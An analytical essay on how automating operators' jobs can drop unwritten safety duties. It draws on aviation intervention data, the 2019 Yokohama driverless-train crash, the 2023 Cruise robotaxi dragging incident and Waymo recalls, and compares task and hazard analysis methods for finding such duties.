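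The reporting forms reinforce this attitude. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives nearly 2,000 reports a week. Its coding scheme has 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the main problem and 16 for contributing problems, but only four for the controller's response. When the researchers asked what was missing, the controllers named 16 more actions, including correcting a pilot's read-back of an instruction and cancelling a take-off clearance.

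The controllers' estimates of how often they adapt are weak evidence. They answered from memory, and the researchers had given them a presentation on resilience before the interviews, which may have encouraged them to see it in their own work. Their account of what they leave out of reports is more convincing, because anyone can check it against the forms.

#### Catches in flight data

The team then looked for corrections in the data that airliners record. They trained an algorithm on 500 flights that were going too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet and 500 that were not, so that it could recognise the conditions that usually came before the excess speed. On some flights that ended normally, the algorithm's estimate of risk rose sharply and then fell. In one case, it fell after the pilot set a lower target speed. In another, the pilot slowed the descent, and the aircraft stopped gaining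 speed in time.

This is about as close as anyone has come to recording an operator noticing and correcting a problem. The team published these two flights as examples and did not estimate how common such corrections were. A falling risk estimate also does not prove that the pilot recognised the danger, since he might have changed speed for another reason.

The recordings also revealed habits. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check that they work, but they can choose when. In 478 of 980 departures from Barcelona, the crew made the check at the same 90-degree turn, as they joined the taxiway beside the runway. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that crews choose this point because they can see the queue for take-off and have no more navigating to do. Researchers would have to ask the pilots whether this was the reason.

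When data don't include the reasons for operators' actions, adaptation can also look like rule-breaking. In an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, only 12.4 percent stayed fully within the published height and route limits for their arrival. Some of the rest may have been avoiding storms and others flying imprecisely, but an engineer cannot tell from the tracks which deviations kept a flight safe.

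### The estimate of 157,000 interventions

NASA researchers have also tried to estimate how many problems operators catch across the aviation industry. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, argued that analysts who study only rare failures rely on an unrepresentative sample of what people do. Barshi (2025) cites that paper and shows the calculation in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a set of NASA webinar slides.

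From 2007 to 2016, commercial jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents. Studies have implicated human error in up to 80 percent of accidents, which would be 310 of the 388. Pilots intervene to manage a malfunction of the aircraft on 20 percent of normal flights. Applying these percentages gives four groups of flights:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human error or intervention | 310 | 48,799,922 |
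| Neither | 78 | 195,199,690 |

Dividing 48,799,922 interventions by 310 accidents involving human error gives about 157,000 interventions per accident. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) uses the same table to show how lopsided the study of human performance is, because researchers study the 310 accidents closely and the 48.8 million interventions hardly at all.

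It says much less about how many accidents pilots prevent. A managed malfunction is not an averted accident. Airliners have spare systems, and many faults would do no harm if the crew responded late or badly. The missing quantity is s from the model, here the share of these malfunctions that would have ended in an accident without the pilots' response. The result depends almost entirely on it:

| Share that would have ended in an accident | Accidents averted | Averted for each accident involving human error |
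|---|---|---|
| All | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

Nobody has measured this share, but it is certainly above zero. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suffered an upset in flight because its computers used readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The crew had no specific instructions for what they were seeing and had to recover the aircraft using their own knowledge, though most malfunctions are very different from this one.

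The comparison also counts interventions and errors differently. The 48.8 million includes every intervention, whether or not it mattered, while the 310 includes only errors that ended in an accident. Pilots make many errors that don't lead to an accident, and a fair comparison would either count those too or count only the interventions that averted an accident.

The 20 percent figure comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of regulators, industry and researchers that reported in 2013. Its sources included data collected by trained observers who sat with the crew on 9,155 flights. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a figure of 20 percent would be less than one percentage point. But the flights may not have been typical of all 244 million, because they came from airlines that had taken part in an audit, and the pilots knew they were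 being watched.

Other choices make the estimate too low. It covers only malfunctions and leaves out bad weather, traffic and other people's mistakes. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found adverse weather on almost 60 percent of observed flights, and only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned. Some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and pilots are expected to check them against other sources. A crew that finds such an error flies the correct pattern, and the flight looks like any other. The estimate also puts the share of accidents due to human error at 80 percent, the top of the published range. A smaller share would make the ratio larger.

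Barshi's slides give a second, bolder figure of 628,865, which assumes that pilots intervene in some way on every flight. It is the number of flights without an accident divided by the number of accidents, which is the inverse of the accident rate. A fleet with no pilots on board and the same accident record would produce the same number, so it cannot be evidence of what pilots contribute.

NASA's team called the calculation a "thought exercise" in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the American pilots' union ALPA. The article nevertheless concludes that pilots intervened "to keep flights safe" 157,000 times for each such accident, and the British union BALPA repeats the phrase. Both unions have an interest in the claim, and the magazine printed the article alongside an appeal to keep two pilots in every cockpit. The safer reading is that pilots deal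 with malfunctions on a large share of flights and that hardly anyone studies how. An engineer could not use the figure to work out p or to decide how good a replacement for the pilot has to be.

### Corrections that keep bad equipment in service

Each time a supervisor at Buncefield freed the gauge, he also removed the most obvious reason to replace it. Researchers who admire operators' adaptability can make every such correction sound like a success, though Holbrook and colleagues accept that when operators regularly make up for flaws in a design, their workload and the pressure on them increase, and the system becomes more vulnerable to surprises.

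In the model, a silent catch does not change L. Suppose that half of all hazardous events come from one faulty part. Replacing the part halves L and therefore the number of accidents. To achieve the same result by improving the operator, the company would have to raise p from 0.999 to 0.9995, which would be difficult because the operator already misses only one event in 1,000. The new part would also keep preventing hazardous events after a machine took over the job, whereas the operator's skill would be lost.

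It is better for operators to correct a fault and then report it than to stop compensating so that managers have to face it. With a tank of petrol, stopping would mean letting the hazard develop to prove that it exists. But the report has to be quick, and somebody has to act on it, because even a clear report, like that of the supervisor who asked for a back-up switch, is not enough by itself.

Automation has an advantage here because a machine can automatically log every correction it makes. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge system could raise an alarm when the measured level disagreed with the filling data, which would have exposed a stuck gauge each time. But a machine logs only the faults its designers programmed it to detect. If they based the automated replacement on a defect log that omitted the 14 failures, the system would neither free the gauge nor record that it had stuck.

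## How duties are lost when the operator is removed

At Buncefield the supervisors were still in the control room, so somebody could free the gauge when it stuck. Once the operators have gone, nobody is there to make up for what the specification left out. Engineers may reuse equipment that was safe only with staff on board. They may define the automated task too narrowly to include a duty, or give the duty to remote staff who cannot see or feel what they need to. A duty can also be neglected because each organisation expects another to handle it. A driverless train in Yokohama and a driverless taxi in San Francisco provide evidence of all four problems.

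### Equipment from staffed trains: Yokohama, 2019

Trains on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama have run without staff since 1994. At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a five-car train left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction. It ran about 24 metres and hit the buffer stop at 25 km/h, although the buffer could safely absorb impacts only up to 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

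The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a break in one of two wires that run the length of the train and signal the direction of travel to the motor controllers. One wire is live on outbound journeys and the other on inbound ones. In the first car, a bundle of cables had rested on the rough upper edge of a stainless steel beam, probably since the car was built in 2013. Vibration gradually wore through the outbound wire's 0.4-millimetre insulation until the wire touched the steel, short-circuited and burned through. The surge of current was too brief to trip the circuit breaker.

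The wire broke during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident, but the train carried on normally because its motor controllers kept the last direction they had received when neither wire was live.

| Journey | Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Direction in the controllers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15 outbound, before the break | Live | Dead | Outbound | Normal |
| 19:15 outbound, after the break | Dead | Dead | Outbound, from memory | Normal |
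| 19:43 inbound | Dead | Live | Inbound | Normal |
| 20:15 outbound | Dead | Dead | Inbound, from memory | Ran backwards into the buffer |

#### Why the automatic checks did not stop the train

Before each departure, the train sends a signal giving its direction to equipment at the station. This time the signal was "outbound", which matched the station's command. It was wrong because it came from a different pair of wires, which select the leading cab and were working properly.

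The designers originally planned to take the report from the wires that command the motors. They changed this at a design review because of a manoeuvre called backward inching, in which a train that has overshot its stopping point backs up slightly. Only the motor wires switch over for this, so the report would have disagreed with the station's command. By preventing that harmless disagreement, the designers also removed the comparison that would have revealed the broken wire. The six other Japanese operators of unstaffed trains all compared several sources of direction information, and their systems held the train if the sources disagreed.

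The train also had a rollback detector, which could apply the emergency brake. Its manufacturer had specified it as for an ordinary train, to detect slow rollback when starting uphill. The detector worked only if one of the direction wires was live, the speed was between 3 and 20 km/h, and the wrong movement lasted more than a second. Both wires were dead, so it had no direction to compare the movement with. This was a common-cause failure, because the broken wire both sent the train the wrong way and disabled the device meant to detect this.

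The last check was a protected section at the end of the track, which makes a train brake if it goes too far. The train detects this section through an antenna in its leading car. The system had already switched to the antenna at the outbound end, which was at the back because the train was going the wrong way. That antenna had to travel 24.586 metres to reach the protected section, but the front of the train hit the buffer after 24.5 metres. The emergency brake came on only because the impact jolted a door open.

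According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the crew of a staffed train are expected to notice abnormal movement, including running in reverse, and make an emergency stop. An unstaffed system has to detect such movement itself. In *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, Ishida and Yamamoto (2022) identify the fundamental cause of one such accident as a motor control system whose design followed that of earlier staffed trains.

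#### Whether a driver could have stopped in time

We can estimate how long a driver would have had to react from the train's recorder. The train began to move at 20:14:57 and hit the buffer about eight seconds later. Just before the impact, its speed was rising by about 1 metre per second every second. A train that accelerates steadily at that rate covers 24.5 metres in 7 seconds and reaches 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h, which matches the recorded speed.

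Suppose that the emergency brake slows the train at the same rate, and that it takes hold t seconds after the train starts to move. The train covers t²/2 metres before then and another t²/2 metres while stopping, so the total distance in metres is

d = t²

| Brakes take hold after | Train stops after |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 metres |
| 3 seconds | 9 metres |
| 4 seconds | 16 metres |
| 5 seconds | 25 metres, just too late |

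A driver would therefore have had a little under five seconds, including the brakes' response time. Sitting in the outbound cab, he would have felt the train pull him backwards and seen the platform slide past the wrong way. An alert driver could probably have stopped the train, but one looking down at a screen might not have. Even if the brakes had taken hold only after six seconds, the train would have hit the buffer at about 17 km/h instead of 25.

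This duty was easy to automate once somebody had thought of it, and a suitable detector would have done better than a driver. On the same assumptions, the train exceeded 3 km/h after 0.8 seconds. A detector that then waited a second before braking would have stopped it within about 3.5 metres, plus a short distance for the brakes to respond.

#### How much the driver's absence explains

An ordinary train with the same broken wire would have stayed at the platform, with or without an alert driver, because its circuits pass on a power command only if there is also a direction command. The line's previous trains lacked this safeguard, but their motor controllers had no memory, so they could not have moved without a live direction wire either. The new train combined a circuit based on the previous trains with a controller made for ordinary ones. Both designs had worked safely in their original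 settings, but together they allowed a train to drive off in a direction nobody had commanded.

The motor controller therefore relied on a circuit that this train did not have, rather than on a driver. A staffed train with the same wiring would also have set off backwards, but removing the driver took away the last safeguard against this fault. The line had run without staff for 25 years, and the investigators knew of no earlier case in which an unstaffed train had set off backwards.

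The rollback detector is better evidence of a lost duty. A detector that covers only slow rolling on a slope may be adequate if a driver will notice any other backward movement, but on an unstaffed train it leaves a gap, which nobody had filled. The train's manufacturer told investigators that the design review had considered movement in the wrong direction and had relied on the detector as a backup. The reviewers had not established whether the detector would work when the direction wires were dead.

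After the accident, the railway changed the train so that its report to the station came from the motor wires. It reprogrammed the controllers to apply power only when exactly one direction wire is live, a change that alone would have prevented the accident. The emergency brake now comes on if the wheels turn while both wires are dead. The railway also removed the relay for backward inching, the manoeuvre that had led the designers to change the report.

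### Gaps between companies

The Yokohama train's manufacturer had bought the detector and the motor controller from two other companies, and disagreed with both about what their devices did. The manufacturer regarded the detector as an important protection against collisions and thought it should work whenever a train reversed unintentionally. The detector's maker called it a subsidiary function that was not part of train protection.

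The train manufacturer also thought that the controller used its memory only for braking. The controller used it for applying power too, and its maker assumed that the train's circuits would already have checked the direction. The train manufacturer received the specifications of both devices near the end of the design work. It said that the specifications did not explain these unusual features.

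Nobody had clear responsibility for making the whole train safe. The railway was replacing its fleet for the first time and had little design expertise, so it expected the train manufacturer to take the lead. The manufacturer had never designed this type of train. It thought its job was to fit the devices together and that each supplier was responsible for the safety of its own device. Suppliers also kept some details of their devices secret for commercial reasons.

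Between December 2008 and July 2010, the companies held 63 design meetings. The Japan Transport Safety Board found no record in the design-review minutes that anyone had settled who was responsible for what. It recommended that companies designing unstaffed trains agree on their responsibilities and identify hazards before starting the design, then verify the safety of the whole system at the end.

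A driver can cover such gaps without knowing they exist. He stops a train that is going the wrong way, whichever company's component sent it there. When automation replaces him, somebody else has to take responsibility for how the parts behave together, and no supplier of a single part can do that.

### Finding out what the car has hit: San Francisco, 2023

At 21:29 on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal stopped in the path of a Nissan because traffic from the other direction blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

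Cruise (2024) published an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The law firm's remit did not cover safety processes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents and drew safety lessons from them.

| Time relative to the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
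| 4.8 seconds before | Paths that the taxi predicts for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| 2.9 seconds before | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 seconds before | Taxi starts to brake |
| 0 | Taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | Taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds after | Taxi starts to pull over with her underneath |
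| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 seconds after | A slipping wheel triggers a stop |
| 8.8 seconds after | Taxi stops for good |

#### Why the taxi moved again

The taxi's collision procedure treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a person, even if the software could not identify what the taxi had hit. The response also depended on where the impact was. The sensors had a poor view of the area close to the car, and the software wrongly registered a hit on the side. That triggered a manoeuvre to pull over into the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off to find a place to stop.

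Exponent found no contributing hardware or software faults. The taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a state in which the car has come to a stable stop. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the risk need not be the lowest possible. With a person under the car, pulling over to a supposedly safer place was far more dangerous than staying still.

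Exponent also concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have realised that the car had hit something and investigated before driving on. The software classified the impact and chose a manoeuvre, but nothing in Cruise's procedure required it to confirm where the woman was. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them. If her body had not made a wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

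Koopman recommends that an automated car not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be underneath. Tracking alone could not meet that requirement, since the taxi had already lost track of the woman. Software would have to treat a person who has just disappeared near the car as possibly still there.

A car that never moves after a collision would also create hazards, because it might block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Cruise had already been heavily criticized for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. But a short wait would have done very little harm here. The taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second, and remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact.

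#### The comparison with a human driver

Human drivers do not always perform this duty either; the driver of the Nissan fled the scene. Exponent judged how an alert and attentive driver would behave, which is a demanding standard, and did not estimate how many real drivers would do the same.

The taxi also had an advantage over a person before the impact, because a computer can respond much faster. Exponent thought that a reasonable driver probably could not have avoided the woman once the Nissan had hit her. The taxi could have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane, but it started about half a second too late. After the impact, a person would probably have done much better than the taxi did.

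The software also missed an earlier warning, because it compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with the taxi's path but did not consider that they might collide with each other. A driver who saw someone stranded in front of a moving car in the next lane might have slowed down, though Exponent thought only some reasonable drivers would have reacted even to the collision itself. Engineers can easily leave out watching for other people's accidents when they define the task as keeping the car's own path clear.

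Koopman and Widen list other incidents in which driverless taxis failed to do things that drivers routinely do. One dragged fallen power lines and emergency tape down a street, and another drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving driverless taxis, many of which interfered with its work. A stationary taxi can delay a fire engine without hitting anything, and a specification that defines safety only as avoiding collisions does not count that delay as a failure.

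### Duties passed to remote staff

Cruise still had contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 miles away, who could connect to a taxi that needed help. They connected quickly on the night of the accident, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and being able to "see and hear the bumps".

The remote staff had enough information to suspect that somebody was badly hurt, but the taxi did not stay stopped long enough for them to decide what to do. If it had, they could have judged from video and sound, but they could not have got out and looked underneath. A driver could have done that, and would also have felt the impact. Remote staff depend on the cameras, microphones and connection that the designers gave them, and on the software keeping the vehicle stopped long enough for them to use these.

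Drivers also call for help after an accident. A bystander phoned the emergency services two minutes after the impact, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called them. When rescuers arrived, they had to use the taxi's communication system to ask remote staff to keep the vehicle still. Koopman recommends that remote staff alert the emergency services immediately whenever they have reason to think someone may be hurt. This would turn something most people would do unprompted into an assigned duty.

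The company was also slow to learn what the contractors knew. Cruise initially classed the accident as minor, apparently based on the contractors' description, and raised it to the most serious category two hours after the impact. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer who had looked at data from the remote centre sent the first company-wide message that the taxi had dragged the woman. Two employees recalled some discussion of the dragging during the night, but Cruise's investigators found no conclusive evidence that any employee had known of it on the evening of the accident. This finding does not rule out that the contractors knew, because they were not employees.

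A driver at the scene can notice an injury, keep the car still, call an ambulance and tell the company what happened. At Cruise, these jobs were divided among the car's software, contractors in another state and an incident team that had to piece the events together. Even if each had done its part well, they would still have needed clear rules for handing over to one another. Koopman recommends a written plan for what information each group must pass to the next.

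In Yokohama, two dispatchers watched all the trains and stations on the line. No alarm warned them before the train left Shin-Sugita. They learned of the accident from an emergency-brake message, a passenger who pressed the call button, and station staff. The brake message came only after the impact. The train moved for about eight seconds before the impact, and even a dispatcher watching the right screen would have had less than five seconds to notice and stop it. Staff in the station heard an unfamiliar noise but could not see the train.

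A duty performed remotely also depends on the network connection. Koopman and Widen describe a group of driverless taxis that became stranded after a nearby concert overloaded the mobile network, although the concert was not on their street. They ask what would happen in an earthquake, when many cars might need help at once and the network might be down. A driver in each car could still move it out of the way. A company that relies on remote staff therefore has to show that the car will be safe whenever they cannot reach it.

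### School buses and flooded roads, 2025 and 2026

Recent recalls of driverless cars show that a duty can be lost even when engineers include it in the software. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or began to stop for such buses, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

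Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software feature meant to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some cars waiting for a school bus registered that they might be in its way and moved off to clear the road.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had captured much of the evidence. Good Morning America reported in December that Austin school officials had counted at least 19 times since August that a Waymo car had passed a stopped bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

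Both traffic law and the software included the duty to stop, so it was not hidden. But the software lacked a firm order of priority between two instructions, to stay still for a school bus and to keep out of a bus's way. Most drivers would know without being told that staying still matters more when children may be crossing. Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer takes precedence over waiting for the bus, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

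Both instructions had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. An update to a different function brought them into conflict, long after the driver had gone. A check made when a company first removes its drivers is therefore not enough, because any later software change can stop the car from performing a duty it used to perform.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do before deciding on a recall. A faulty software release can put the same mistake into thousands of cars, while a human driver's mistake affects one bus at a time. The company can correct all of those cars within days, but only after somebody notices the pattern. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October.

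Drivers also have to judge whether a flooded road is safe to cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross, which could lead to a loss of control. Detecting the water was not always enough to make the car stop, as a cautious driver would when unsure of the depth.

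When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. As an interim measure, it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps by 20 April 2026. Under the new limits, the company makes part of the decision a driver would have made about whether to set out. The limits should keep cars away from many floods, but a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and the car would then have to recognise the danger and stop.

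## Finding hidden duties with task analysis

Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault only after their cars had driven past stopped buses. Finding a duty is safer while the operator is still at work, because he can keep performing it and answer questions about it. Task analysis is a family of methods for describing, step by step, what people do in a job and what each step requires. Hazard analysis starts with what could go wrong and identifies what prevents it. Both can expose hidden duties, but not always the same ones.

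A short job is enough to compare the methods. A driver brings a train into a terminus, walks to the cab at the other end and leaves in the opposite direction. The hidden duty here is to notice if the train sets off the wrong way, as the driverless train in Yokohama did. The steps below are simplified, and a real rule book would have more.

### Breaking the job into steps

Hierarchical task analysis divides a goal into sub-goals and then into smaller steps. It also records a plan for when to do the steps and in what order. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three researchers used the method to describe how Kenyan nurses feed sick babies through a tube. They defined the purpose and boundaries of the analysis, then broke the goal down, aiming for 3 to 10 sub-goals under each goal. They stopped when they agreed the description was detailed enough for its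 purpose.

For the terminus, the result might look like this:

1. Close the arriving cab: apply the brakes, switch the cab off.
2. Walk to the other end.
3. Set up the departing cab: switch it on, enter the train's number, select "forward", test the brakes.
4. Check that the train may leave: signal, doors, platform.
5. Depart: release the brakes, apply power.

*Plan: do steps 1 to 3 in order and wait for the departure time. Do step 4, and repeat it until every check passes. Then do step 5.*

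An engineer could use this list to make sure the new system covers assigned duties such as the brake test. But the list doesn't include noticing which way the train moves. The analyst stopped at "apply power", the last thing the driver does with his hands. Watching more departures might not help, since on a normal day a driver who checks the direction looks much like one who doesn't.

The first description of a task also depends on its sources. The researchers in Kenya based theirs on their own professional experience and a manual of clinical procedures. A first description based on a railway's rule book will lack the duties that the rule book leaves out.

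### Asking what happens if a step goes wrong

In safety-critical task analysis, the analyst takes the finished list and concentrates on the steps that affect a hazard. For each step, they ask what would happen if the driver skipped it, did it at the wrong time or did it incorrectly. They then ask how anybody would notice and whether there would be time to recover.

Suppose the driver selects "reverse" by mistake in step 3. When he applies power, the train moves towards the buffers. He would see the platform sliding past the wrong way, and he would brake. The analyst has now recorded the duty as the way to recover from a mistake in step 3.

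A method that starts with operators' mistakes tends to find the duties that correct those mistakes. The analysis found this duty only because the list contained a step that could cause the hazard. If the driver correctly selects "forward" but a broken wire loses the command, he has made no mistake, and the analysis may miss the duty.

The question about leaving a step out is especially useful for steps that automation makes unnecessary. A computer doesn't need to walk to the other cab, so step 2 disappears from the specification. But the driver passes every door on his walk and may see a sleeping passenger or smell an overheated brake, so somebody has to ask what else the walk achieves before it is removed.

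### Interviewing drivers about real incidents

The critical decision method is a structured interview about an incident in which the operator's judgement made a difference. The operator first tells the story without interruption. He and the interviewer then build a timeline and mark the points where he had to make a decision. They go back over each point, and the interviewer asks what he saw, heard and felt, what he expected to happen, and what else he considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what would have been different in the dark or what a trainee would have missed.

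A driver whose train once rolled back as he left a sloping platform might say that he felt his body tip the wrong way before he saw the platform move. A rule book is unlikely to mention that cue. *The Impact of Railway Automation on Train Driver Tasks and Skills*, by Brandenburger and Naumann of the German Aerospace Center, lists the "feeling of traction" among the perceptual skills that drivers of semi-automatic trains should maintain by sometimes driving manually. Remote staff would lack this cue unless someone gave them a substitute.

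The method needs an incident to discuss, and few drivers will have had a train set off the wrong way under power. Memory is also unreliable, and people can sincerely name the wrong cue, as in the experiment Polanyi described. It would be sensible to test a cue in a simulator before building a sensor for it.

### Asking what feedback the controller needs

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that STPA covers conflicting commands, human decisions and organisational causes as well as broken components.

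The analysis has four steps, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes from the method's handbook. The first is to define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses and hazards to prevent. Here, the hazard is a train moving in an unintended direction.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The driver commands the direction, power and brakes. He gets feedback from the instruments, the view through the window and the movement he feels.

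In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions. They take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For "apply power", these might be:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example at the terminus |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The train stays in a station that is on fire |
| The controller gives it | The motors are set to drive towards the buffers |
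| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The train starts before the doors have closed |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Power stays on after the train has started moving backwards |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. For example, a controller might keep the power on while the train moves backwards because its only information about direction is its own command to move forwards. It therefore needs a measurement of the actual movement that does not depend on the command. A driver sees the movement through the window and feels it through his seat, although nobody may have designed either for that purpose.

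STPA is the most reliable of these methods for exposing the duty to notice wrong-way movement. It doesn't need a driver to mention the duty, make a mistake or have lived through an incident, and it covers the broken wire. But it finds only what is needed to control the processes in the diagram. A driver who reports a lurch in the track helps control the track's condition, so if the diagram includes only the train, the analysis will miss his report.

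### Following ordinary variation

Erik Hollnagel, who wrote about work as imagined and work as done, also devised the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). Analysts describe each activity by what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has. They link the activities, then ask how each one varies on ordinary days and how this variation affects the others.

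For example, *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial whose timetable allowed at least 10 minutes for changing direction at the terminus. If a driver arrived late and had only four minutes, he would walk faster and see less of the train on his way. He might also still be reading the display when the train started to move. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they weaken two checks on the same departure.

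FRAM can show that a late arrival makes wrong-way movement harder to notice, but only if somebody has already listed noticing it as an activity. It is better at showing how duties depend on one another than at finding a duty that nobody has listed.

For the terminus, the methods might together produce this list:

| Duty | Cues | Hazard it controls | Who performs it after automation | Method most likely to expose it |
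|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look over the train while walking to the other cab | Sleeping passenger, smell of a hot brake | Passenger locked in, fire | Staff or cameras for the passenger; nobody for the brake unless a sensor replaces the driver | Safety-critical task analysis |
| Test the brakes | Pressure gauge, response of the brakes | Train cannot stop | Automatic test or depot staff | Hierarchical task analysis |
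| **Notice wrong-way movement** | Platform slides the wrong way, pull of the acceleration | Collision with the buffers | Automatic protection, if it has independent information about direction | **STPA**; interviews can add the cues |
| Keep up the checks after a late arrival | Clock, messages from the control room | Rushed check misses a fault | Automation, which does not hurry | FRAM |

### Starting from the new system

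All these methods can start with the job a person does now, but railway engineers often start with the specification of the new system instead. R2DATO, a European research project on automatic trains, did this for three software modules that would take over much of the driver's work at GoA3 and GoA4. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025) reports the results.

The modules have 45 functions between them. For each output, the engineers asked what would happen if it was missing, appeared when it should not, came early, came late or was incorrect. That makes 225 questions even if each function has only one output.

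Wrong-way movement is on their hazard list because the specification includes a function that determines the running direction, and that function can fail. Existing safeguards include an interlock that allows only one active cab and a roll-away protection system, which brakes the train if it moves against the direction selected at the active driving desk. In the analysis, the tolerable failure rate for the direction function with these safeguards is one per 100,000 hours, which requires only "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. In a fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, that rate would allow up to five failures a year, which the safeguards would have to catch.

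The analysis assumes that these safeguards are fully independent of the automated functions. An STPA analyst would ask where the roll-away protection gets the intended direction when no driver selects it. If the automation supplies it, the protection could still detect a broken wire between the automation and the motors. But if the automation selected the wrong direction, the train's movement would match that selection, so the protection would not react. Foreste and Viacava say that the design team still needs to check the safeguards.

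Foreste and Viacava also acknowledge that their approach cannot find hazards from parts of the operation outside the specification. A driver's duty that nobody has turned into a function has no output, so nobody asks what happens when the duty is not performed. Finding such duties requires a second analysis that starts from how the railway operates. Foreste and Viacava expected another team in the project to do this, but did not know whether anyone had planned to combine the results.

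#### The open points

The engineers found some duties by checking whether existing rules still worked without a driver. Under European rules, a passenger alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it within 10 seconds. The driver can override the brakes and keep going. With nobody in the cab to do this, a burning train could stop in a tunnel. The rule leaves the driver the duty of keeping the train moving to a safer place, and the engineers asked whether the rule could be changed.

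Foreste and Viacava found that codes of practice assume a driver, and that none covers GoA3 or GoA4 in complex railway environments. They list 20 safeguards that need discussion with the designers, many of which do not exist yet. Several concern fires, when, for example, somebody still has to tell passengers which way to walk to avoid the smoke and make sure the overhead line is dead, even if there are no staff on board.

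They also ask for more detail on coupling and uncoupling trains, emergencies, driving rules and how the automation should react to danger. The specification assumes that the module that drives the train needs only basic integrity, but the analysis could not confirm that this is safe enough, and the disagreement is unresolved.

An earlier project analysed a previous version of the specification and sent the designers its list of hazards, with little further discussion. Some of the problems it identified remained in the next version. A list of missing duties is of little use unless somebody has the time and authority to change the design.

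### Starting from the people who do the job

Drivers can point out what the documents lack. For *Function Analysis for Human-Machine Teaming for Semi-Automated Trains*, Sun, Boy and colleagues (2024) identified critical situations from the incident database of the French railway SNCF and asked drivers to check them. The drivers confirmed the findings but also described critical situations with elements that were not in the database. The team planned to put drivers in a simulator next and compare what they did with the tasks assigned to them in the design. Any difference could point to an unwritten duty.

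The British interviews by Hunter and colleagues lasted 45 to 75 minutes each. Some questions were deliberately vague, such as one about the strangest object the person knew of on a track. Such questions can reveal hazards that an analyst would not think to ask about. The drivers differed most over how much control they cede to signallers, so an engineer who interviewed only one driver might mistake a personal habit for normal practice.

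The interviews also suggest how much an analyst can miss by recording "drive to the next station" as a single step. Drivers have to know, kilometres in advance, where the signals and level crossings are and the right speed for entering a station. Learning a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months.

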